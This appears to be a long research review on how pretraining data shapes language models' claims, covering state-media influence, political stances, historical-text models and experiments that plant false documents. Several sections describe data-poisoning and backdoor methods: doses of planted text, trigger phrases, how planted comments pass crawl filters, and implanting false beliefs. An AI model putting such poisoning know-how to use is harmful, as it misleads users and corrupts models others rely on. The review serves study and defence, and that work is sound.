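*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, from November 2026, reports no new experiments. It argues that attribution is mainly useful for explaining why some data has an effect. Developers can test an explanation on new data and use it to decide what to train on next, whereas a ranking of documents applies to only one model. The paper accepts that it would be proved wrong, and that attribution wouldn't be worth the computation, if filters based on attribution did no better than filters that take less computation to run, given the same total computing budget.

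The paper separates several claims that need different evidence. For the Rothschild myth, influence scores might point to a set of comment threads. Reading the threads might suggest an explanation, perhaps that they repeatedly put the family's name next to the word "bankers". That explanation would remain a guess until investigators could use it to predict the effect of threads they had not yet scored. They would need a controlled training experiment to show that removing such threads could fix the problem. Even a successful experiment would not prove that the explanation was right, because the threads have other things in common.

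No known study has applied influence estimates to a conspiracy claim. The closest work deals with planted errors and toxic language. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a test in which researchers fine-tune models on deliberately corrupted facts and try to trace the resulting false answers back to the corrupted examples. This task avoids most of the difficulties of tracing a widespread myth, because the falsehoods are new to the model and the researchers know which examples contain them.

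Matlin and colleagues' main example is a 2025 study of toxic language by Zachary Coalson and colleagues. Coalson's team trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and scored the documents by their estimated influence on its toxic output. Dropping the 10% with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text.

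Scoring whole documents was too coarse, because the scores mixed toxic passages with common words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then looked for small clusters of influential tokens and trained models to avoid about 2% of all tokens. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

The same approach might not work for a conspiracy theory, because people can state one entirely in ordinary words. Someone would first have to label the passages that affirm the claim.

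The search would also need to cover far more text than Matlin and colleagues' did. Their project used about 37,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, yet their sample contained less than 0.5% of the documents in Dolma 3. If 1,000 documents in the corpus contained a myth, a random sample of that size would include only four or five.

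## Comparing models trained on different text

Researchers can compare models, or versions of one model, that were trained on different text, instead of estimating the effect of a change in the training data. The most thorough comparisons so far cover state media and party politics, and they offer only indirect evidence about conspiracy theories.

### State media in Chinese training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports six studies, five of them on China, of whether government control of the press affects what models write. The team searched the 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open corpus filtered from Common Crawl, for wording from two sets of articles that the Chinese state had demonstrably shaped. The first was 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that some team members had earlier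 traced to central government scripts. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought.

To compare two documents, the team counted how often each five-word sequence $g$ occurs in the first ($a_g$) and in the second ($b_g$), and calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_g a_g b_g}{\sqrt{\sum_g a_g^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g b_g^2}}$$

Two documents that each contain 100 different sequences and share 20 of them score 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One thought 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other thought 94.8% did.

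The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. That is about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, or 12 times if documents matched to Wikipedia by their text are also counted. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. For pages about soccer and the weather, the share was close to the overall rate.

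Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked all of those domains would still keep almost nine-tenths of the matches. The ten domains with the most matches included those of a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. Most of the matched pages share passages with a state article rather than reprinting all of it, and the team thinks more of the matches come from standard official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet than from direct copying. This also makes responsibility harder to assign, since the wording may have come from a government office even when the page in the training data belongs to an unrelated company.

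Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic can search those companies' training data, so the team gave five of their models a completion test. It used 2,000 phrases of 20 words, half especially characteristic of the state articles and half of other Chinese web pages. Given the first ten words, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for phrases from the other pages. The team counted a completion as a match if fewer than 40% of its characters had to change to match the original, a much looser standard than the exact match that Liu and colleagues required. Many of the phrases are also slogans, such as the formula that introduces Xi's thought, or the call for party members to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses". The models have clearly absorbed official language, but they could have learned a slogan from any of thousands of pages,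 including foreign reports that quote it.

### Further training on scripted news

Training a large model twice, with and without state media, would have cost too much. Waight and colleagues instead took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model with very little Chinese in its original training data, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They made three versions, using:

- newspaper articles that followed a government script
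- other articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length from CulturaX, without any that matched the state collections

The researchers saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every copy the same post-training in English. Each copy then answered 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training, and chose the one more favorable to the Chinese government. If the extra documents had made no difference, GPT-4o would have chosen the copy's answer about half the time.

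After 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model won almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favorable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the versions gave different answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news answered no and described the political system as a hybrid, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

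The scripted articles had a larger effect than ordinary Chinese web pages, so not all Chinese text has the same effect. They also had a larger effect than the unscripted news, which covers similar events in the same years and also comes from state-controlled newspapers, so neither the subject matter nor the period can explain that difference. Something about how officials write the scripts must matter. It could be their content or their repetition, since many newspapers print versions of the same script and the scripted set probably has more recurring phrases than the others.

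The experiment differs from commercial training in several ways. The team trained Llama 2 on the Chinese articles last, and models tend to retain recent text better than earlier text. Llama 2's training data also included little other Chinese text, whereas commercial models are trained on state media mixed in with everything else. The team got similar results with Llama 3.1, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to one model. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much. Because the team added thousands of articles at a time, the results don't show the effect of any single article.

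The scripted articles changed the answers most in Chinese. They also changed answers in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese, and had some effect in English. This suggested a way to test commercial models whose training data is secret.

### The same question in two languages

If a model relies more on text in the language of the question, Chinese state media in its training data should make its answers about China more favorable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each came from. The assistants picked the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favorable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

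A language model judged the Chinese answer more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The pattern held for about 950 questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites about Xi or the Communist Party.

The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its own media probably supply much of the text in that language about its politics. The team asked four models 4,941 questions in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, the models' answers tended to be more favorable to the government in the national language than in English. Where the press was free, the answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the national one. Questions about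 the United States and China in the same languages did not produce this pattern, so the models were not simply more positive about every government in those languages.

The team ran these tests between late 2023 and early 2025. For a companion website to *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, it repeated the completion test and the language comparisons on models current in 2026. Every newer model still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They also completed the state phrases much more often than the older models had. Across 38 countries, press freedom and the pro-government slant had a correlation of −0.89.

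Comparing models from different developers is less informative than comparing languages. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favorable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the team's questions. But DeepSeek also works under Chinese regulation and chooses its own post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of its training data.

### Why no single study settles the matter

Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive alone, and that each result has other possible explanations. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six results. The corpus search shows that state text is available to developers, though a company may have filtered it out. In the Llama experiment, training on such text changed a model, but only under unusual conditions.

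The language gap also has other possible explanations. People who write in Chinese may think better of their country than people who write about it in English, even when no government scripts what they write. Post-training might have taught a model to adapt its tone to the likely reader. Among the 37 countries, those with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways, such as how much independent writing exists online in their languages.

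Some of these alternatives explain one result but not another. National feeling among ordinary writers could produce the language gap, but it does not explain why scripted articles moved Llama 2 further than matched news from the same state-controlled press. A quirk in how developers post-train models in Chinese would not create a pattern across 37 other countries. The combined evidence is therefore fairly strong, although nobody outside the companies can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that never trained on state media.

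Governments also shape the web by censoring it. If officials delete criticism before Common Crawl can copy it, the remaining text is more favorable to them, even if they publish nothing themselves. Part of a model's slant may therefore come from missing pages. A corpus search could not find the source of that part of the slant, and removing documents could not undo it.

### Political stances in three corpora

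In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues compared existing models from three families with separate training data: Olmo 3 7B, trained on Dolma 3 and then on a smaller selection called Dolmino 3; Falcon2 11B, trained mainly on RefinedWeb; and Pythia 12B, trained on the Pile. They randomly sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of the four pretraining datasets.

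Two language models sorted the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. In a test on news articles labeled by people, the models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the counts may understate the share of left-leaning text. Even so, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55 in pretraining data and 4.5 to 6.3 in Olmo 3's post-training data.

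GPT-5.4 mini then recorded whether documents supported or opposed eight policy positions, such as restricting migration or expanding the welfare state. On 200 hand-labeled documents, its labels had an average precision of 77% and found 88% of the stances. For each position, with $s$ documents in support and $o$ opposed, the stance of a corpus is

$$\frac{s-o}{s+o}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. To score the models on the same scale, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help voters choose a party in seven European countries. They varied the wording and the instructions and collected 2,160 answers to each statement. Every model and every dataset thus received eight scores, and the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sets.

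| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after training on example dialogues | Those dialogues | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after training on preferences | Those preferences | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, the final assistant | The same preferences | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
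| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88. Olmo 3's base model already matches its pretraining data about as well as the later versions match theirs, so its political leaning was mostly in place before post-training. Pythia's result is not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the model's many invalid answers.

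A correlation over only eight policy positions is weak evidence. Ceron and colleagues call the intervals for the significant correlations tight, but Falcon2's runs from a moderate correlation to an almost perfect one. Averaging the seven rows adds less than it seems to, because five of them describe stages of the same model and all seven use the same eight positions. Those positions also aren't independent, since people on the left tend to agree about most of them. If a model and a corpus both lean left, their scores will be similar on most issues for that reason alone.

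There is a more serious problem. The four pretraining datasets resemble each other so closely that their stances have an average correlation of 0.96. If a model $M$ has a correlation $r_{MA}$ with its own corpus $A$, and $A$ has a correlation $r_{AB}$ with another corpus $B$, then the model's correlation with $B$ has a lower limit:

$$r_{MB} \;\ge\; r_{MA}\,r_{AB} - \sqrt{(1-r_{MA}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}$$

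The correlation is 0.92 between Olmo 3 and Dolma 3, and 0.96 between the two corpora. Olmo 3 must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.77 with the other corpus, which it never trained on. That is a strong correlation, and with eight positions it would still be significant. The results are consistent with models reproducing the general political make-up of English web text, but they cannot show that a model got its stances from its own corpus in particular. Ceron and colleagues describe the relationship as "associative rather than causal".

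### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers train new models only on text from before a chosen date, and these provide a much sharper contrast. A modern model that imitates a writer from 1900 still has parameters shaped by text published since, which Broadstreet's *History LLMs* describes as an inability to forget. Training only on earlier text avoids this problem.

The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX*, which produced the antisemitic tavern-keeper, were trained on about 3.1 billion words printed between 1800 and 1918. Most of the documents are issues of newspapers and other periodicals. Szymon Kocur, who built the models, removed documents with terms that suggested a later date, including 331 that contained "Hitler", and estimates that 0.04% to 0.38% of the remaining text is more recent than 1918. When he asked the largest model when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described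 a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

These models have no post-training, system prompt or retrieval, and were trained on almost nothing from the modern web. The tavern-keeper must therefore come from the older Polish texts. Few other findings tie an antisemitic output so firmly to a body of text, but this one rests on a single continuation, and Kocur's prompt had already raised the "Jewish question".

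Kocur therefore also ran a test with neutral prompts, taken from documents that name no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model named such a group in 320 of 2,577 continuations, or 12.4%. He read 32 of the 320, in random order, and judged three to be prejudiced. If those 32 are typical, about 1.2% of all the neutral continuations contain prejudice against some group. With so few examples, the real figure could plausibly be from 0.4% to 3%. Using language models as judges did not give a better estimate, because they disagreed widely. Five of them judged an earlier selection of 301 continuations, and the share they called prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%.

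Even this contrast points only to the corpus as a whole. Kocur did not trace the tavern-keeper to any newspaper, and he compared his models with modern Polish ones on vocabulary and spelling but not on prejudice. The corpus also doesn't represent everything Poles wrote at the time. One library's digital collection supplied 78.6% of the text, and 62% of the scanned documents came from Austria-Hungary, mostly from Kraków and Lwów. A corpus with more print from Warsaw might have taught the models different stereotypes.

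Other historical models produce similar material, though their developers mostly warn about it rather than measure it. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model of Classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on English text from before that year and warns that the model may write offensive things. Books from Harvard Library make up 97.68% of its corpus, and its developers say it reflects "one possible 1913 worldview". They did not study how a different mix of sources would have changed the model.

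The largest is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained only on English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor reports on an analysis of talkie by three researchers in *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a headline that calls the model exclusionary, racist and sexist. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that the training text includes writing from long before the 1930 cutoff. A claim from talkie could therefore be decades older than 1930.

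Levine and colleagues also trained pairs of models with the same architecture, one on text from before 1931 and one on the modern web, to test whether the older text was enough for a model to learn to program. Researchers could ask both models in a pair about Jews and banking, and any difference in their answers would not be due to architecture. The Ranke-4B models have training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Comparing them might show whether particular antisemitic claims became more common as text from the 1920s and 1930s entered the training data. No known study has used either set of models in this way.

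### From state media to fringe conspiracy theories

The Llama experiment and the historical models are good evidence that the make-up of the training data changes a model's stance and the narratives it defaults to. Neither can identify which document produced which claim. Waight and colleagues also measured favorability and did not count false claims, and a model can describe a government favorably without making a false statement.

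Fringe conspiracy theories are also much rarer in training data than state-coordinated text. In CulturaX, 1.64% of Chinese documents matched state-coordinated text, while extremist or hateful text makes up about 0.05% of Dolma, and antisemitic conspiracy theories are only part of that. The 6,400 articles that changed Llama 2 were all the new text the model received at that stage, but the same number scattered through Dolma's 5 billion documents would be about one in 800,000.

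A conspiracy theory's share of the whole corpus may matter less than its share of the pages on its subject. If 2,000 pages in a corpus discussed whether the Rothschilds own the world's central banks, and 1,200 of them affirmed it, the myth would be almost invisible in an audit of the corpus, yet most of the model's training text on the question would support it. Researchers have not measured this share for any antisemitic myth. It could be high for an obscure claim that nobody has refuted, and lower for a famous forgery like the *Protocols*, which museums and historians discuss at length.

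Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot, phrases its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. English-language conspiracy theories seldom meet these conditions. Believers constantly reword them, and English has plenty of competing text, including uncensored refutations. Developers also have a stronger reason to train their assistants not to repeat antisemitic myths than to correct a flattering description of a foreign parliament, so a slant in favor of a government may survive post-training more easily.

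The conditions are more likely to hold when a state itself spreads the conspiracy theory in a language with few independent sources online. Persian is a plausible case, and chatbots handle antisemitism less well in Persian than in English. But that gap could also come from weaker post-training in Persian. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment like the one with Llama 2, using Persian state media and a matched set of other Persian news.

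## Experiments that add false documents to training

Researchers can test whether false text changes a model's answers by adding some to its training data. They train two copies of a model on the same text in the same order, except that certain documents are false in one copy's data and true in the other's. If the copy trained on the false documents repeats the falsehood more often than chance differences between training runs would explain, the false documents caused the difference. This can show that a known amount of false text is enough to produce a claim, but not that a commercial model learned the same claim from similar documents.

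The comparison copy needs true documents because any extra training changes a model. Tian and Rizoiu taught a 9-billion-parameter model false capital cities and then gave it 14,042 exam questions on a wide range of subjects. Its accuracy was 4.39 percentage points lower than the original model's. A copy trained on the true capitals scored only 0.31 points higher than the one trained on false capitals, a difference that could easily be chance. Without that copy, someone might have blamed the false capitals for the drop.

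### Arson arrests in the Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu's main test with real misinformation used the Facebook posts about the 2019–20 bushfires. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson, but police had charged only 24 people over deliberately lit fires. The researchers further trained a small open model on one of three sets of text: the misleading posts, versions corrected to match the police's account, or neutral passages. They trained three models on each set, using different random seeds. The model is listed as Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters in the appendix, but as the newer Qwen3.5 in the main text.

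Each model trained on 256,000 tokens. In one condition, 100 short passages from the misleading posts made up 1.76% of that text. The other two conditions had corrected or neutral passages in the same positions. All the models also trained on true passages that gave 183 as the number of people facing legal action of any kind, so they could have learned the number without the false posts.

The researchers then gave each model 12 prompts that asked for summaries, opinions or public briefings about the fires. No prompt contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson. Two annotators, who did not know which model had written each answer, agreed in every case on whether the answer said that people had been arrested for arson.

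| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in reply to prompts that did not mention arson. Requests for a public briefing were the most affected, with seven assertions in nine answers.

The three models trained on the misleading posts asserted arrests in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers, while none of the other six models did so more than once. If the posts had made no difference, the chance that these three would all rank above the other six would be 1 in 84. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the experiment covers only one small model and one false story.

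In a single run with 25 misleading passages, the model asserted arrests in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 5 of 12 for its counterpart trained with 100. One run is too few to show how the effect depends on the number of passages.

### The number fades and the story stays

Tian and Rizoiu also asked the models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires. A quarter of the way through training, the models trained on the misleading posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies. By the end, they did so in 3 of 48, but most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which was also wrong. No model in any condition gave the correct figure of 24 at the end of training.

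Models trained on neutral text often answered 133 too, so that number did not come from the misleading posts. But models trained on those posts were more likely to give a number that was far too high. Tian and Rizoiu checked each final reply against thresholds of 50 and 100. The true figure is below both, but the reply was above the threshold in 86 of 96 checks after training on misleading posts, 68 after neutral text and 48 after corrected posts.

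Only seven of the 15 answers that asserted arson arrests gave the number in the posts, 183, and others gave 13, 18 or 133. Tian and Rizoiu compare this with human memory, in which the gist of a story tends to outlast exact figures. Language models may do this partly because many different numbers fit the sentence equally well, so only the posts make 183 more likely than the others.

This makes a false claim harder to trace. One model wrote that "13 people were arrested for arson". A search of its training data for that phrase would probably find nothing, even though the posts are very likely why it mentioned arrests.

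To find out which part of the posts the models learned the story from, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. They trained three models on each combination and collected 12 answers for each.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral text) | None | 0 | 0 |
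| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 | 5 |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the false story from the wording, whichever number came with it, and this story replaced the true account. Models trained on the wording about charges described people as charged in at least half of their answers, but models trained on the wording about arrests never did.

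### What the models learned from corrections

The corrected posts seldom led models to claim that there had been arson arrests, which suggests that text on the same subject is not harmful in itself. But models trained on these posts learned to talk about charges without learning how many people had been charged. They gave a wrong number in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as models trained on the misleading posts (17) and far more often than those trained on neutral text (2). In a typical mistake, a model wrote that police had charged 14 people.

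This is only indirect evidence about debunkings. The corrected posts gave the police's account in place of the false one, whereas a debunking usually repeats the false claim and then denies it. Tian and Rizoiu left out the one rebuttal they found among the posts, so they did not test the effect of such text.

Putting the facts in the prompt worked better. When four further prompts explained the difference between the legal categories, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on misleading posts included a claim that anyone had been arrested.

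Tian and Rizoiu also used a guessing game about capital cities to test whether false facts affect decisions. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each country. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, a model answered seven yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used its answers to pick one of eight cards. Training on the false statements raised the share of games that ended on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, but it also caused other mistakes. In a follow-up, they replaced the true statements with false ones in one model's training, then retrained it on the true capitals. It again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but it won only 10.8% of games, slightly less than chance. A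 copy that had never seen the false statements won 88.4% after the same retraining. Direct questions can overstate or understate the effect of false text.

### Whether planted text survives data collection

The researchers trained these models on the false text after pretraining had finished. In ordinary pretraining, a crawler first has to collect a false comment or article, which then has to pass the developer's filters. Deliberately putting harmful text into training data is called "poisoning". *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted on someone else's website would be collected and pass the filters.

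They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid posting on real websites, they replaced existing comments in saved pages with short questions and answers of their own, about 38 words long on average. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of these comments. They then applied filters from Dolma 3, of which the rules on length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages, the language filter 40.4% of those, and the quality filter 47.1% of the rest. About 5.5% passed all three stages, so the chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the corpus is

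$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013 = 0.13\%$$

At that rate, someone would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 planted pages into the corpus. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). But an attacker would have to post on every page in the archive that has comments to reach 0.13%.

The estimate also applies to people who post conspiracy theories because they believe them. Pages that kept their original comments passed the filters slightly more often, 7.2% of the time. Planted advertisements do not work this way, because their text loads through JavaScript and so never reaches Common Crawl.

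Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, about two-thirds of the planted claims kept their meaning. Rewriting could therefore preserve a myth while removing the wording an investigator would search for.

### Changing a model's preferences from the start

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested whether false text in pretraining affects the finished assistant. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens from Dolma. In one experiment, 0.1% of the text consisted of invented conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to another or always got a factual comparison wrong, such as by insisting that California is larger than Texas. The experiment used 100 such comparisons, with about a million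 tokens for each if the team divided the text evenly.

After post-training, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the planted answer and its opposite, using questions that were not in the training data. Models trained on the planted text favored its answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues call this belief manipulation. It requires no trigger phrase, so it affects every user who asks about the subject.

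Graf and colleagues used the same kind of test to study how the effect depends on the amount of added text. They wrote short texts that favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, and trained separate models for each pair. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, these models preferred the favored company than clean models trained without the texts did, averaged over the three pairs. Clean models of every size preferred it slightly more than half the time.

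| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.001% | After post-training, 0.01% | After post-training, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
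| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

Raising the dose of false documents 100-fold less than doubled the effect in the largest base model, which fits the idea that the first few documents affect a model the most.

Post-training removed most of the effect in the larger models. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, the remaining differences of two or three points could be due to chance. The texts in the table looked like chat transcripts, which are rare on ordinary web pages. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, the 0.1% dose still affected base models strongly, but after post-training the effects at the two largest sizes were 0.1 and −0.3 points.

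The two teams therefore disagree about how well planted preferences survive post-training. Zhang and colleagues found a lasting effect in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while Graf and colleagues found that the effect shrank as models grew to 1.3 billion. They used different post-training data and different comparisons, and either might explain the disagreement. In both studies, most of the planted claims were also easier to teach than an antisemitic myth would be. A model's training data contains little that would favor Renault over Citroën, but it contains many refutations of the *Protocols*.

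### Medical misinformation

Medicine is a harder test because a corpus contains much accurate text on the same subjects. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues mixed fake medical articles into The Pile, an open corpus with a large collection of biomedical papers. GPT-3.5 wrote the articles, which made false claims in the style of research papers. In the first experiments, the fake articles were 0.5% or 1% of the training text of models with 1.3 billion parameters.

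A later experiment used a much lower dose. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the finding that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, about 2,000 articles, increased harmful content by 4.8%. The models trained on false articles did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles how a model encounters a real myth, because the training data contained ordinary text about vaccines alongside the false articles. But the effect was small, and the researchers tested base models by having them continue phrases such as a vaccine's name followed by "dangers". They did not test whether the misinformation would survive the post-training that a medical assistant receives.

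### Why 250 documents were enough for a hidden trigger

People often cite a much lower figure, 250 documents, as the number needed to change what a model says. DFRLab cited it when predicting that articles from the Pravda network would skew models' answers. The figure comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025). They trained models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and did not study beliefs.

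Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 planted documents, the attack worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

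A trigger phrase is much easier to teach than a false belief. The phrase appears only in the added documents, where gibberish always follows it. A corpus with 250 pages that affirm a myth about the Rothschilds may also contain thousands that deny it or describe the family's real history. To have learned the myth, the model would also have to repeat it in answer to ordinary questions, whereas a model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until someone uses the phrase.

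Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers survive post-training, and they say that more complex behaviors might need more data. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish trigger survived post-training at a dose of 0.001%, but they tested beliefs only at 0.1%. So 250 documents is not a threshold for propaganda. It might be a better guide for claims about an obscure person or event, since there would be little competing text.

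### Editing part of a real training run

The experiments described so far added text that the researchers had chosen or written. *Rewriting History*, by Nadkarni and colleagues, comes closer to directly testing whether a model's knowledge depends on documents that were already in its corpus. They used OLMo 2, for which the Allen Institute published the training data in its original order and copies of the model saved during training.

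They first found questions that the model had learned to answer during one stretch of pretraining. They then searched the text from that stretch for documents related to those questions, swapped them for unrelated ones, and repeated the stretch from the saved copy with everything else unchanged. If the new model could not answer the questions, the original model must have depended on the removed documents.

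One test used simple facts, such as that Picasa is a product of Google. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned both names in a fact (0.5% to 4.7% of the documents), the models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than if they had always guessed the most common answer. When the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either name (17.3% to 43.7% of the documents), the models learned none of the facts.

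So the obvious supporting documents explained only part of what the models learned. The rest could have come from earlier text or from documents that mentioned only one of the names. Likewise, a model trained without any page that mentions both the Rothschilds and central banks might still connect them.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested exam questions, using keyword search to find related documents. On one set of questions, replacing the best matches reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.8% to 46.8%. Always giving the most common answer would score 26.9%. Moving related documents to an earlier point in training raised the same model's accuracy on a set of science questions from 11.9% to 59.4%.

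The experiment also shows how much training runs vary. For the removal test, Nadkarni and colleagues chose only exam questions that the original model had answered correctly. When they repeated the same stretch of training with the same documents in the same order, the new models answered only 78% to 90% of those questions correctly. They attribute this to small differences in how the work runs across many processors. They therefore repeated every run three to five times, and a test of a conspiracy claim would also need repeated runs.

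Each edited stretch lasted only 150 or 500 steps near the start of pretraining. A model that didn't learn a fact during that stretch could learn it from later documents, and it would probably learn a widespread myth that way. The facts were also true, and nobody has used this method to find out where a model learned a conspiracy theory.

### How firmly models hold implanted facts

A model that repeats a planted claim when asked may drop it as soon as a user objects. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested this in *Believe It or Not* (2025). For each of 24 false facts, they separately trained Llama 3.3 70B, an already post-trained Meta model, on 40,000 computer-written documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and were consistent with one another. Some of the false facts were plausible,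 such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, and others were blatantly wrong, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

The models usually applied the plausible falsehoods in related tasks. A model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The models also kept most of these beliefs when the researchers told them that someone had trained them on something false, or had another model argue with them over four turns. Giving a different model more time to reason made almost no difference.

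Blatant falsehoods were much less robust. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but flagged it as an error when asked to find mistakes in a text. A classifier applied to a model's internal activity could also distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, though it failed on the most plausible ones.

Slocum and colleagues also put the false facts in the model's instructions instead of its training data. The model used them in its work but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept whatever facts appear in their prompt. When challenged, those models also abandoned the facts more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

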